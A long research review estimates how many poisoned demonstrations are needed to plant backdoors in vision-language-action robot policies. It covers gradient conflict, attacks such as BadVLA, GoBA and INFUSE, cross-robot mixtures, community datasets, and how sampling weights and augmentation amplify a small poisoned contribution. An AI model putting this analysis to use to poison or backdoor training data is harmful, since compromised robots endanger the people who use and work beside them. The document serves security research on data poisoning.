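In *ATAAT*, Chen, Long and colleagues (2026) measured a similarity of about −0.4 when they fine-tuned OpenVLA on poisoned data. Huang and colleagues found a much weaker conflict on OpenVLA-OFT, where similarity averaged −0.10 and was negative in 68% of measurements.

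The effect depends on the poisoned share of the data. If that share is p, one small step of ordinary gradient descent at learning rate η changes the error on the poisoned data by approximately

ΔL_p = −η [ (1 − p) g_c · g_p + p |g_p|² ]

When the similarity is −κ, the error falls only if

|g_p| / |g_c| > κ(1 − p)/p

At a 1% poisoning rate, the poisoned gradient must be about 40 times as large as the clean one if their similarity is −0.4, and about ten times as large if it is −0.10. At a 10% rate and a similarity of −0.4, it must be 3.6 times as large. These ratios are calculated, not measured. If the sizes of the gradients and the angle between them stayed the same as the clean dataset grew, the number of poisoned demonstrations needed would grow in proportion to the dataset.

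They change during training, though. As the policy learns the ordinary tasks, the gradient from clean data shrinks and the poisoned data has more influence, so the conflict may only delay the backdoor. The conflict can also fade once the policy has learned to detect the trigger, as in the small model described earlier, where clean demonstrations produce no gradient on the trigger's weight.

A negative similarity is not proof that a backdoor has failed, either. If training settles at a point where the two kinds of data still pull on the parameters, the pulls must cancel:

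(1 − p) g_c + p g_p = 0

The gradients then point in exactly opposite directions, however well the backdoor works.

Chen and colleagues nonetheless conclude that gradient conflict is the main reason earlier attacks fail. At a 5% poisoning rate in the Spatial suite, the three plain poisoning methods they tested reached at most 13.1% target success, and clean success fell to between 4.5% and 17.5%. Chen and colleagues argue that the conflict stopped training from converging. If clean updates had only overwhelmed the poison, the policy should still have been able to do the ordinary tasks.

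The results of their own method only partly fit that argument. The method adds a faint change to the poisoned images to bring the similarity close to zero, and it needs no control of training. In the Long suite, target success was 84.7% with this change and 3.2% without it, but clean success without it was still 88.1%. An ordinary visible trigger therefore did not ruin training in this test, so it is doubtful that plain poisoning alone caused the earlier collapse.

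The result suggests that reducing the conflict can help a great deal. However, the faint change may also make the poisoned images easier to tell apart from clean ones, which would help the policy learn the backdoor regardless of the conflict. The effect of the change also depended on which public image model the researchers used to design it. Target success in the Spatial suite was 81.4% with a model closely related to OpenVLA's image encoder, but 14.2% with an older kind of image classifier.

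### Why plain poisoning failed in *BadVLA*

*BadVLA* (2025) reported an even more complete failure of plain data poisoning. The researchers added a fixed visual trigger to images, paired it with random actions and mixed the result with clean data. Clean success on OpenVLA fell from at least 95% to 0% in all four suites. They also recorded an attack success rate of 0%, but this follows from their formula:

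ASR = min[1, (1 − T/T₀) · C/C₀]

Here T and C are the poisoned policy's success rates with and without the trigger, and T₀ and C₀ are those of an unpoisoned policy. If C is zero, the attack scores zero whatever T is. In that case the poison has destroyed the whole policy, so the zero score doesn't show that the policy resisted the poison.

Random actions could contribute, since they give the policy no consistent behaviour to learn, but they can't easily account for a fall to zero. In the posture-trigger experiments by Guo and colleagues, random movements lowered SmolVLA's clean success by at most about 23 points compared with reversed ones. *BadVLA* does not state how much of the data was poisoned in this comparison, and a very high rate or unsuitable training settings could also be responsible.

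The later studies that succeeded in planting whole tasks used a different kind of poisoned demonstration. In GoBA, human operators steered the simulated arm through the attacker's task from start to finish, with the trigger object in the scene. Each recorded action led to the next recorded image, so the demonstrations showed what to do halfway through the task as well as at the beginning. When an attacker instead pastes a trigger onto an ordinary recording and changes the action labels, the images still show the arm following its original path, so the policy gets no examples of the situations the planted actions would create.

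A long task makes it easier to cause a failure but harder to make the robot complete a task the attacker chose. In *BadVLA*'s recordings, triggered movements drift further off course until the grasp fails, and the drift attack described earlier exploits the same build-up of error. *BadVLA* also argues that long tasks protect robots, because a small disturbance can fade over hundreds of steps. This is plausible when the attacker needs a precise result.

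### What control of training adds

The attack in *BadVLA* disrupts the robot's movements without teaching it a specific action. The attacker first trains the policy's image-processing part to represent triggered and ordinary images very differently, then freezes it and trains the rest on clean data. When the trigger appears, the rest of the policy receives a representation unlike any it was trained on, and the robot moves incorrectly. Average attack success was between 96% and 98%, but the attacker controls training, so the result doesn't show how many poisoned demonstrations someone who only contributes data would need.

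Huang and colleagues' method reaches the attacker's goal with very few poisoned demonstrations. With five in each suite, it averaged between 75% and 80% target success on each of four policies, compared with 8% to 18% for GoBA and BackdoorVLA. In the Long suite, it averaged 68.6%, compared with 8.1% for the stronger of the two earlier attacks.

The method trains separate weights on the clean and the poisoned demonstrations, so whoever runs the training has to know which are which. Someone who only contributes data can't use this method, because a developer who could identify the poisoned demonstrations would presumably delete them.

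The comparison on OpenVLA-OFT also favored the new method because it started from a policy that had already learned the clean tasks. The two earlier attacks started from OpenVLA's general weights and had to teach the clean tasks and the attacker's task together. Clean success under GoBA in the Long suite was only 58.2%, so its low target success may partly reflect a policy that was bad at long tasks in general.

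Huang and colleagues' component tests help show how much gradient conflict matters. In the Spatial suite, separating the updates without adapting the trigger object to the policy gave 20.4% target success. Adapting the object but training a single shared set of weights gave 68.8%, and doing both gave 86.4%. Adapting the trigger made a larger difference than separating the updates, though both helped. The researchers used the policy's own weights to adapt the trigger, so the 68.8% did not come from poisoned data alone.

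A test of the full method on a real arm used two poisoned demonstrations and 200 clean ones for each of four tasks. The attacker's task was the same throughout, so the policy was trained on eight demonstrations of it. In 80 trials with the trigger, the robot failed its proper task 72 times and completed the attacker's task 46 times. On the hardest of the four tasks, which required two successive movements, the robot succeeded in 30% of trials without the trigger but completed the attacker's simpler task in 70% of trials with it. How hard a planted task is to learn depends on the task itself as well as on the number of demonstrations.

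### A separate count for each behaviour

These results make it unlikely that a single number of poisoned demonstrations is enough for every attack on a robot policy. On OpenVLA, five poisoned demonstrations in a suite caused failure in 94% of triggered episodes, but the robot completed the attacker's task in only 8%. If a near-constant number exists, it must differ between causing failure and redirecting the whole task, and again between a mug and a knife. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more poison in language models. In robot policies they appear to, at least within small fine-tuning datasets.

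To redirect a whole task, an attacker probably needs some demonstrations to teach the policy when to switch and others to teach it the attacker's task, unless the clean data already covers that task. A larger clean dataset could reduce the number needed to teach the task, because the policy would already have learned to grasp and place many kinds of object. It could also increase the total, if training on the additional recordings makes the arm return to ordinary behaviour whenever it strays from the few poisoned examples. No study has measured how often the policy completes the attacker's task with different numbers of poisoned demonstrations in datasets of different sizes, so nobody knows which effect is stronger.

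## What happens in mixtures of many robots and tasks

The poisoning experiments described so far trained each policy on one kind of robot, and usually on a few closely related tasks. Pretraining mixtures are much more varied. The best known is Open X-Embodiment, the source of OpenVLA's 970,000 episodes. Researchers at 21 institutions built it by pooling 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023, *Open X-Embodiment*). It has more than a million demonstrations on 22 embodiments, including single arms, two-armed robots and four-legged ones. *Survey* (2026), an online catalogue of robot datasets, still listed it at that size in August 2026. *OXE-AugE* (2025) expanded 16 commonly used Open X-Embodiment datasets to 4.4 million demonstrations by editing images of other robots into the recordings.

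The source datasets vary greatly in size. Franka arms appear in the most datasets, but the xArm and a robot built by Google account for the most demonstrations, because of a few large datasets. According to *OXE-AugE*, the four most common robot types make up over 85% of the real data. The other 18 types would then average less than 1% each, or at most about 8,000 demonstrations in a mixture of a million (calculated). A poisoned demonstration on one of these rarer robots would therefore be mixed with far fewer demonstrations from the same robot type than one on a Franka.

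OpenEAI still includes Open X-Embodiment in the pretraining data for its policy, OpenEAI-VLA. SmolVLA's developers instead used volunteers' recordings from the LeRobot platform, a pool that has grown quickly. A newer batch, Hugging Face's *Lerobot Community Datasets v3*, has 50,622 episodes from 235 contributors. It covers 46 robot types, but nearly three quarters (calculated) of its 791 datasets come from the SO-100 and SO-101 arms. In August 2026, *Survey* counted 264,338 episodes from this family of arms on the Hugging Face site, some of them simulated. The Allen Institute for AI has compiled its own set of 38,059 episodes from the same pool.

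### Which clean data competes with a poison?

Adding 10,000 recordings of a two-armed robot makes a mixture larger, but it isn't obvious that they would weaken a backdoor planted in recordings of a small tabletop arm. Suppose each source dataset j has N_j clean demonstrations and an interference factor s_j. The factor is 1 if its demonstrations oppose the backdoor as strongly as clean demonstrations of the poisoned task on the same robot, and 0 if they don't oppose it at all. If an attacker has to match a fixed fraction a of whatever opposes the backdoor, then

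m* = a · Σⱼ sⱼNⱼ

Suppose a = 1% and the mixture contains 320 clean demonstrations of the poisoned task and a million other demonstrations. The attacker needs about three poisoned demonstrations if the other data doesn't interfere, and about 10,000 if it interferes fully. With an interference factor of only 0.01 for the other data, the attacker needs about 100. Even very weak interference would therefore matter in a mixture this large, although these figures are calculated and nobody has measured the interference factors.

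The formula doesn't account for the slots in training batches that clean recordings take up, whichever robot they come from. With a fixed number of training steps, the required number of poisoned demonstrations therefore rises with the size of the whole mixture, even when every interference factor outside the poisoned task is zero.

Huang and colleagues measured how often clean data and a backdoor interfered with each other's learning within a single suite of tasks on one robot. In ordinary shared training, clean data interfered with the backdoor 62% of the time, and the backdoor interfered with the clean tasks 56% of the time. Repeating the measurement between a poisoned dataset and data from each of the other robots in a mixture would give a rough idea of the interference factors, but no one seems to have done this.

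#### Reasons to expect little interference

A policy's inputs and outputs differ greatly between robots. O'Neill and colleagues converted every dataset to a common format with one camera view, a text instruction and seven numbers for the gripper's movement. They call this alignment coarse. Camera positions still vary between datasets, and the seven numbers can be positions or velocities, absolute or relative, in different coordinate frames. Training also normalises each dataset's actions separately, so the same seven numbers can produce very different motions on two robots.

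A policy trained on such data can probably identify the robot it controls from the image alone. It could then learn partly separate responses for each robot, in which case a clean demonstration on one would do little to correct a planted response on another. *OXE-AugE* describes a similar risk, that policies overfit to particular combinations of robot and scene.

Pretrained policies also tend to do badly on robots they have not trained on. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) starts from this problem and treats fine-tuning on demonstrations from the new robot as necessary. *LAP* (2026) concludes that putting all robots' actions into one format is not enough to make skills transfer. If ordinary skills transfer this poorly between robots, the clean data that counteracts a backdoor might be only the few hundred or few thousand recordings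 most like the poisoned ones.

An attacker could then plant a backdoor with few poisoned demonstrations, but its reach would be limited. Poisoning recordings of an SO-101 arm, for example, would compromise the policy on SO-101 arms and perhaps on no other robots.

#### Reasons to expect shared features to matter

All the robots still use the same network. Its image and language components learn to recognise cups, drawers and instructions from every source, and they can learn to recognise a trigger in the same way. Sharing the network could help an attacker if a trigger learned on one robot works on another, but it could hinder the attack if training on clean data from other robots keeps altering the features that the backdoor relies on.

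*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) gives some evidence that features carry over to a new robot. It tested a policy called VLAct on a simulated humanoid that was absent from the preceding stage of robot training. VLAct succeeded in 51.0% of tasks after fine-tuning on half of the humanoid's demonstrations, while the best competing policy reached 48.8% after fine-tuning on all of them. The policies also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of earlier robot data.

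How far a backdoor spreads from one robot to others may depend on how the policy represents actions. The 3-billion-parameter policy in *LAP* learns from actions expressed in language, which keeps them close to what the underlying vision-language model has already learned. On robots it had never trained on, its success rate was about 30 percentage points higher than that of policies trained with earlier recipes. A backdoor might also spread further in such a policy, since the action labels would mean the same thing on every robot, but this is speculation.

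### Skills that crossed from one robot to another

The most useful indirect evidence comes from RT-1-X and RT-2-X, policies that O'Neill and colleagues trained on an early version of the mixture, with data from nine robot arms. They used two existing designs, RT-1 and RT-2, and ran 3,600 trials on six robots.

One test gave Google's robot tasks whose objects and skills were missing from its own training data but present in Bridge, a dataset recorded on a different arm, the WidowX. RT-2, trained only on the Google robot's data, succeeded in 27.3% of trials, while RT-2-X, trained on the mixture, succeeded in 75.8%. When the researchers retrained RT-2-X without Bridge, success fell to 42.8%. Bridge therefore accounts for about two thirds of the gain (calculated), although each figure comes from a single trained policy.

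A backdoor would have to transfer between robots in much the same way. The WidowX recordings taught the policy to connect certain words and objects with certain behaviour, and the connection then worked on a robot whose own recordings never showed it. A backdoor with a trigger word also connects language with behaviour, so it could probably transfer too, at least in some cases.

The analogy's weak point is the amount of data. Bridge is one of the larger sources, and *Survey* lists its current version at 60,000 demonstrations. The result shows that a robot can learn something from a whole dataset recorded on another robot. It doesn't show that three recordings would be enough, or that a policy trained on a large mixture would retain what it learned from them.

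The smaller policy, RT-1-X, has only 35 million parameters and shows some evidence of interference. On Google's robot, RT-1 succeeded in 92% of trials when trained on that robot's data alone, but RT-1-X succeeded in only 73%. On the WidowX, success fell from 40% to 27% at one laboratory and from 30% to 27% at another. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, meaning the network was too small to learn everything in the mixture. RT-2-X, with 55 billion parameters, did not have this problem and scored 91% on Google's robot.

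So data from other robots can degrade ordinary behaviour when the network is small. A planted behaviour with only a handful of demonstrations would presumably degrade at least as easily, unless its trigger is so distinctive that the rest of the mixture doesn't affect it. In a large network, the same data seems to interfere less and transfer more, and both effects would help an attacker. SmolVLA and OpenVLA fall between the two policies in size, and the results don't show at what size the change happens.

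Robots with little data of their own gained most from the mixture. RT-1-X outperformed the original laboratories' methods on four of five small datasets. A policy therefore relies more on other people's recordings when it controls such a robot, which may make these robots more vulnerable to poisoned demonstrations in those recordings.

### Does the count grow with the number of tasks?

Mixtures of many robots also contain many tasks, and the small simulated experiments have given conflicting results on whether each task needs its own poisoned demonstrations. The drift attack by Xu, Shang and colleagues seemed to need them in every task. Xu and colleagues found that a red dot still worked as a trigger in an unfamiliar task suite, but a trigger word did not. When they planted both together, the gripper opened in 99% of usable episodes in that suite, slightly more than with the dot alone.

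Suppose a dataset has K tasks with n clean demonstrations each, so that N = Kn, and an attack needs one poisoned demonstration in every task. Then

m* = K = N/n

One poisoned demonstration per task is 2% of the clean data when each task has 50 demonstrations, as in LIBERO. The required count grows in proportion to the dataset if people add new tasks, as the fixed-fraction hypothesis predicts, but stays constant if they record more demonstrations of the same tasks. Clean data doesn't dilute the poison in either case. An experiment that enlarged a dataset by adding tasks could therefore seem to confirm the fixed-fraction hypothesis, even though the count grew only because there were more tasks to poison.

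In Open X-Embodiment, the number of poisoned demonstrations needed also depends on what counts as a task. O'Neill and colleagues report 160,266 tasks and 527 skills. One poisoned demonstration per task would be 160,266 demonstrations, about a sixth of a mixture of one million, while one per skill would be only 527. Many of the tasks presumably differ only in the object or the wording. If a policy treats "pick up the red cup" and "pick up the blue cup" as nearly the same problem, an attacker wouldn't need separate poisoned demonstrations for each.

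These numbers are also for an attacker who wants the fault to appear in every task and on every robot. An attacker who cares about only one task on one robot needs to poison only that task, so the relevant number of clean demonstrations might be quite small, however large the mixture is.

The gripper fault probably didn't need poisoned demonstrations for every task because neither the command nor the dot's position in the image changed between tasks. That consistency is easier to achieve within LIBERO, where all four suites use the same simulated arm and cameras, than across laboratories. Xu and colleagues also tried moving the dot to the bottom-right corner of the image, which cut the success rate of the purely visual backdoor from 99.5% to 85.5%. A real object used as the trigger would appear in a different part of the image on almost every robot. An attacker who wanted the backdoor to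 work on many robots might therefore need poisoned demonstrations for each common camera arrangement, as well as for each robot whose gripper commands differ.

Different cameras wouldn't directly affect a trigger word, because it has no position in the image. But a large mixture contains many more phrasings of requests than a single LIBERO suite, which could make the trigger less reliable. A policy trained on that variety may also understand language better, and so respond to the word more consistently. RT-2-X's new skills suggest this is possible, though its network is more than a hundred times the size of SmolVLA.

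### Projecting three episodes onto a community collection

For the earlier LeRobot collection of 22,900 episodes, the 1% rate assumed by Bühler and Schutera gave about 230 poisoned episodes, and a constant count would give three. Both figures are based on treating the collection as a larger version of the Lego dataset. But the 320 clean Lego episodes all showed the poisoned task on the same arm in front of the same cameras, while the collection combines 481 datasets that average only about 48 episodes each (calculated). If only clean data from the same task and setup counteracts the poison, 1% of the relevant data is less than one episode, and a single poisoned episode might be enough.

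Counting the training samples that come from poisoned episodes gives another estimate. Hugging Face's page for the newer collection includes a sample training command with 200,000 steps and a batch size of eight, which makes 1.6 million samples on one graphics processor. The collection has almost 26 million frames, so most would never be used, and each episode would supply about 32 samples. The three poisoned episodes in the Lego experiment supplied about 3,000 samples altogether, if its batch size was also eight. Matching that number in the newer collection would take about 94 poisoned episodes on one processor, or about 12 on eight processors if each handles its own batch of eight.

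The table extends the four calculations to the larger collections, and none of its entries is a measurement. The last row assumes one processor, even sampling and episodes of equal length.

| Assumption | 22,900 episodes | 50,622 episodes | 264,338 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant count | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1% of the whole collection | 230 | 510 | 2,600 |
| 1% of an average source dataset, rounded up | 1 | 1 | 1 |
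| As many exposures as in the Lego experiment | 43 | 94 | 490 |

One person may be able to supply even the number of episodes in the highest row. Contributors to the newer collection uploaded an average of 215 episodes each, and the most active one supplied 57 datasets, or about 3,600 episodes if those datasets were of average size (both episode figures are calculated). *Survey* mentions a single repository with 11,000 simulated episodes. Bühler and Schutera note that their method reuses existing frames, so 230 episodes would require no new recording. For a collection of this size, whether an attack needs a fixed fraction or a constant count therefore affects how conspicuous it would be more than whether one person could carry it out.

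The effect of a given share of poison can also vary between datasets, which is another reason not to rely on the 1% rate. Syeda and Elmahallawy poisoned 20% of two datasets from the same model of arm and trained the same policy, SmolVLA, on each. The visual trigger from *BadVLA* succeeded on 38% of test frames for one dataset and 82% for the other. The posture trigger from Guo and colleagues succeeded on 86% and 74%, respectively. With results this different on two datasets from one kind of arm, the same share of poison is unlikely to have a predictable effect across 46 kinds of robot.

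No one appears to have published an experiment that poisons a full cross-embodiment mixture and counts the demonstrations needed to compromise the policy. The closest studies use one simulated arm or one family of low-cost arms. A useful experiment would fix the poisoned demonstrations and the number of times the policy trains on them, then add clean data one kind at a time: first more demonstrations of the poisoned task, then other tasks on the same robot, then other robots. If only the first kind weakened the backdoor, the size of the whole mixture would be a poor guide to how many demonstrations an attacker needs.

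### Surviving fine-tuning

A backdoor planted in a pretraining mixture also has to survive users' fine-tuning on clean demonstrations. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) planted backdoors while training policies on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, and then fine-tuned the policies on clean data. Its method, INFUSE, kept an average attack success rate of 91.0% across three policies in simulation, compared with 38.8% for *BadVLA*. But an INFUSE attacker controls the training and puts the backdoor only into the parts of the network that fine-tuning barely changes, mainly those that process images and language. Someone who only contributes data can't choose where the backdoor ends up. When the researchers trained it into all of OpenVLA's parameters, the success rate after fine-tuning was 42.2%, and ordinary data poisoning with a fixed visual patch left only 7.8%.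 Compromising a user's fine-tuned policy could therefore take many more poisoned demonstrations than compromising the pretrained one.

One of their tests is also relevant to whether a backdoor can transfer between robots. They fine-tuned the policy SpatialVLA on clean Bridge data and tested it on a simulated WidowX, whereas LIBERO uses a Franka arm. On three of the four tasks, even the unpoisoned policy succeeded less than 30% of the time, so those results are hard to interpret. On the fourth, putting an eggplant in a basket, the unpoisoned policy always succeeded, while the INFUSE policy succeeded in 96% of trials without the trigger and in none with it. The policy can't have learned to fail in response to the trigger from the clean Bridge data, so the backdoor seems to have transferred from one arm to the other. However, the attacker controlled training, and the backdoor only made the policy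 fail at the task, which is the easiest kind of fault to plant.

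## How sampling weights and copied data enlarge a small contribution

The projections for the LeRobot collections assumed that training samples every episode equally often, but developers of large policies rarely do that. They give each source dataset a sampling weight so that a few huge datasets don't dominate training. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that these weights are usually set by rule of thumb. This weighting can cause training to sample a recording from a small dataset dozens of times as often as an average recording, whether or not it is poisoned.

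### Weights set by hand

Developers often set each dataset's share by hand. In *VLA Foundry* (2026), a framework for training VLAs, a ratio of 1:2:1 draws a quarter of each batch from the first dataset, half from the second and a quarter from the third. Shares in the *SPEAR-1* (2025) mixture range from 35% for DROID, a large dataset recorded on Franka arms, to 0.1% for a cable-routing dataset. *ACE-Ego-0* (2026) sets weights for groups of datasets so that large, noisy collections of human video don't overwhelm the robot demonstrations.

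Other developers calculate the weights from dataset size. According to the same survey, π0's developers weighted each dataset in proportion to n^0.43, where n is its size. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026) uses the square root of the number of frames. Under the square-root rule, a dataset a hundred times smaller than another gets a tenth of its weight, so each of its frames is sampled ten times as often as a frame from the larger dataset.

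Ghosh, Walke and colleagues (2024) trained *Octo*, an open policy, on 800,000 episodes from 25 Open X-Embodiment datasets. They first weighted each dataset by its number of samples, then doubled the weight of those they judged to have more diverse tasks and surroundings and lowered it for a few with many repetitive episodes. *OpenVLA* (2024) reused these weights.

*Re-Mix* (Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues, 2024) lists the experts' weights for RT-1-X and RT-2-X next to each dataset's share of the time steps. The cable-routing data made up 0.43% of the time steps and got a weight of 1.56%, about 3.6 times its share. Google's own robot supplied 40.9% of the time steps and got a weight of 26.8%. For most of the other datasets, the weight is close to either 1.2 or 2.4 times the share (calculated), which suggests that the experts doubled the weight of the ones they favoured. For RT-2-X, O'Neill and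 colleagues also mixed the robot data about one to one with web images and text, so each robot dataset supplied only about half its nominal share of the training samples.

### The amplification factor

Suppose a source dataset contains n of the mixture's N episodes and has a sampling weight w. If training draws S samples, each episode in that source supplies Sw/n of them on average. Under proportional sampling it would supply S/N. The ratio of the two is the amplification factor:

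A = w / (n/N)

In a hypothetical mixture of one million episodes, one source has 1,000 episodes, 10 of them poisoned, and a sampling weight of 2%. The source holds 0.1% of the episodes but supplies 2% of the samples, so A = 20. Together, the 10 poisoned episodes get as many exposures as 200 would under proportional sampling.

Published recipes contain larger factors than this. The table takes its weights from Octo and OpenVLA and its episode counts from *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), which trained on many of the same datasets. The last column is calculated.

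| Policy | Source dataset | Episodes | Weight | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octo | Stanford Hydra | 550 | 6.0% | 87 |
| Octo | Austin Buds | 50 | 0.3% | 48 |
| Octo | Austin Mutex | 1,500 | 3.0% | 16 |
| Octo | Google robot (RT-1) | 79,499 | 17.0% | 1.7 |
| OpenVLA | Stanford Hydra | 550 | 4.4% | 78 |
| OpenVLA | Austin Buds | 50 | 0.2% | 39 |

Octo's training ran for 300,000 steps of 2,048 samples each, which works out to 768 samples for an average episode and about 67,000 for one from Hydra. In the SPEAR-1 mixture, training samples a Buds episode about 26 times as often as a DROID episode.

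Much of this comes from the length of the recordings rather than anyone's preference. Octo's starting weights count samples, so a dataset of long episodes gets more weight per episode. The RT-X comparison counts time steps, so it better shows how much the experts' judgement adds. The largest factor there is 3.6. In Octo, an attacker would gain little over other recordings in the same source by making one recording very long, because the data loader takes at most 100 random steps from a recording at a time.

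Each exposure to a poisoned sample would also count for much less in an update than it did in the small red-dot experiments, because Octo and OpenVLA both trained with batches of 2,048, compared with eight in those experiments.

OpenVLA's training passed over its data 27 times, so even with an amplification factor of 1, an episode of 120 time steps would supply about 3,200 exposures (27 × 120). Changing the weights during training could matter too. OpenVLA's developers gave DROID a weight of 10%, then removed it for the final third of training because the policy was learning it poorly. A backdoor planted in DROID would have had no reinforcement during that final third and might have faded, as backdoors did in the language models of Souly and colleagues.

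Developers probably upweight the data they care about most by the largest factors. To test their mixtures, Hejna and colleagues added 25 demonstrations for each of a few tasks on their own robots and made this set 5% of the final mixture. If the set held 125 demonstrations, as their task descriptions imply, training sampled each one about 140 times as often as it would have under proportional sampling.

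### When the size of the mixture drops out

Weights also change how the required number of poisoned demonstrations scales. A source with n clean demonstrations supplies Sw samples however many recordings it contains. If a backdoor needs E* exposures, the earlier formula for a fixed number of training steps becomes

m* = E*n / (Sw − E*)

The size of the whole mixture, N, does not appear. When the sampling weight and the number of training steps are fixed, adding clean data dilutes the poison only if the data goes into the poisoned source.

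Suppose that 300 exposures are enough and that training takes 40,000 steps of 64 samples. With proportional sampling from a million demonstrations, the attacker would need about 117 poisoned ones. In a source of 1,000 demonstrations with a sampling weight of 2%, the attacker would need about six.

Weights must add up to 100%, however, so adding data to a mixture usually reduces the weight of some existing sources. The next table gives the approximate increase in m* for a small source when the rest of the mixture grows a hundredfold and the number of training steps stays the same. All entries are calculated from exposures alone.

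| How the developer sets weights | Other datasets each grow a hundredfold | A hundred times as many datasets of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 100 times | 100 times |
| Square root of size | 10 times | 100 times |
| Size to the power 0.43 | 7 times | 100 times |
| Equal weight for each dataset | No change | 100 times |
| Fixed weight for the poisoned source | No change | No change |

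So even if the policy learned the backdoor in the same way each time, an experiment on a weighted mixture could find that the attack needs a constant number of poisoned demonstrations, a fixed fraction of the data, or something in between, depending on the weighting rule and how the mixture grew.

A high sampling weight amplifies the clean recordings in a source as much as the poisoned ones, which limits how much it helps an attacker. If the clean data that counteracts a backdoor comes mainly from the same robot and task, the ratio of poisoned to clean data doesn't change, and the attacker's only gain is that the policy trains on the poisoned recordings more often.

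### Weights learned from the data

Re-Mix replaces the experts' judgement with an optimisation in four stages. It first rescales each dataset's actions separately to a common distribution and sorts them into bins. It then trains a reference policy on all the data in proportion to size, and keeps the latest version that has not begun to overfit any dataset. In the third stage it trains a new policy and adjusts the sampling weights at the same time, solving

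min_θ max_α Σᵢ αᵢ [ Lᵢ(θ) − Lᵢ(θ_ref) ]

Here αᵢ is the weight of source i, Lᵢ(θ) is the new policy's average error on that source, and Lᵢ(θ_ref) is the reference policy's. The difference between the two errors is the excess loss, which measures how far the new policy lags behind the reference. Each step raises the weights of sources with high excess loss and then updates the policy on the reweighted data. Re-Mix averages the weights over the run, and the developer uses these averages to train the policy that will control the robot.

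*ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) uses an example to explain why the reference policy's error is subtracted from the new policy's. On one source, the recordings are so noisy that both policies are stuck at an error of 0.90. On another, the reference has reached 0.50 and the new policy 0.60. The difference, called the excess loss, is zero on the noisy source and 0.10 on the second, so the second gets the weight. Weighting by the new policy's error alone would put all the weight on the noisy source, where nothing more can be learned.

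Hejna and colleagues tested Re-Mix on the RT-X data, about 350,000 demonstrations in 11 datasets, using four tasks on real WidowX and Franka arms with ten trials each. Policies trained with Re-Mix's weights beat those trained with proportional sampling by 38% and those trained with the experts' weights by 32% (apparently percentage points). On the full Bridge dataset, divided into 32 groups by scene, Re-Mix made no notable difference. *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026) also found no consistent advantage when it used Re-Mix to balance original demonstrations against augmented segments of them. In one language test, a fixed ratio of 1:2 gave 89% success and Re-Mix gave 73%, but Re-Mix did slightly better in a version with less varied labels.

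ProMix, published in November 2026, makes the search take much less compute. The reference model and the policy used in the search each have only about 15 million trainable parameters, and the resulting weights carry over to larger policies. The search takes 11 GPU-hours, compared with 192 for a Re-Mix search at the scale of a seven-billion-parameter policy. Sima and colleagues also add a term that keeps the weights from concentrating on a few sources. On about 9,500 episodes in seven groups, ProMix reached an average success rate of 76.2% and Re-Mix 74.8%, a difference within the margin of error. Expert weights gave 70.3%, equal weights 68.4% and proportional sampling 64.1%.

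Re-Mix uses "uniform" to mean sampling in proportion to size, while ProMix uses it to mean giving each group equal weight. Equal weights already amplify small groups. The smallest group in ProMix has 368 episodes and the largest has 4,786, so under equal weights an episode in the smallest comes up 13 times as often as one in the largest.

### Would learned weights favour a poisoned source?

Neither study poisoned its data, so the answer has to be inferred from the formulas and from tests on noisy recordings.

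A poisoned recording's weight probably depends mostly on the clean recordings in the same source, because both methods weight whole sources rather than individual recordings. Re-Mix raised the weight of a small dataset called Toto from 3.4% to 16.3%. Hejna and colleagues attribute this to Toto's unusual distribution of actions, and don't think such a rise is necessarily desirable. A poisoned recording in Toto would have been sampled nearly five times as often as under proportional sampling, and one in the Kuka dataset about half as often.

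Sparse poison would have little effect on its source's weight. In ProMix, for given excess losses gᵢ, the best weights are proportional to exp(gᵢ/λ), with λ = 0.1. Suppose 1% of a source's samples are poisoned and the new policy's error on them exceeds the reference's by 1. This raises the source's average excess loss by 0.01 and its weight, relative to the others, by about 11%. With 10% poisoned samples, the weight would be 2.7 times as high. These figures are for fixed losses, but in practice losses change throughout training.

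The reference policy trains on the whole dataset, including the poison. If it has learned the planted behaviour and the new policy has not, the poison adds excess loss and its source's weight rises. This excess loss disappears once the new policy has learned the behaviour too. Random actions that neither policy can predict should add almost no excess loss. Poison that is consistent but slow to learn might therefore raise its source's weight for a while. This would matter more in Re-Mix, which averages the weights over the whole run, than in ProMix, which uses only the last 10,000 of 100,000 steps.

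Hejna and colleagues came closest to testing a corrupted source in a small experiment that replaced the actions in part of Bridge with random ones. When they rescaled the real actions to the same distribution as the random ones, the corrupted part got 15.8% of the weight. With a different rescaling, it got 94.3%, because its errors were much larger than those of the real data. When Sima and colleagues removed the reference policy from ProMix, the weights similarly shifted to noisy sources, and success in the worst group fell by 14.3 percentage points. A badly configured method can therefore give most of its weight to corrupted data. But random actions throughout a source are easy to notice and have no trigger, so they resemble a backdoor only loosely.

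Weighting by quality could work in an attacker's favour. In a simulated task with 300 demonstrations by six people, Re-Mix raised the combined share of the two best operators from 23% to 43% and cut that of the two worst from 44% to 31%. When half the data was kept, the policy succeeded in 77 of 100 episodes with these weights and 53 with proportional sampling. Poisoned demonstrations with random or mismatched actions might lose weight under such a scheme, but complete demonstrations by human operators, like those in the attack by Zhou and colleagues, could look skilled and gain weight.

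Developers also use learned weights to decide which data to keep. When Hejna and colleagues used Re-Mix to cut the RT-X data to a quarter of its size, they kept 72% of a small dataset from a UR5 arm and 12% of the Kuka dataset. They still sampled each dataset at its full learned weight. A poisoned UR5 recording would therefore have had a good chance of being kept, and would then have been sampled more often than before the cut.

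### Copies of a recording

Developers also enlarge datasets by making new demonstrations from old ones. The pipeline behind *OXE-AugE* replaces the robot in each recording with a simulated one that follows the same path, and repeats this for up to nine other types of robot. Processing a 50-frame clip takes about 25 seconds per robot.

If ten of a source's 1,000 recordings were poisoned, augmenting every recording could produce 100 poisoned recordings among 10,000. Under the fixed-fraction hypothesis, the attacker gains nothing because the poisoning rate is still 1%. Under the near-constant hypothesis, having ten times as many poisoned recordings would help if copies work as well as fresh recordings. Training would sample poisoned recordings more often only if the source's sampling weight rose with its size.

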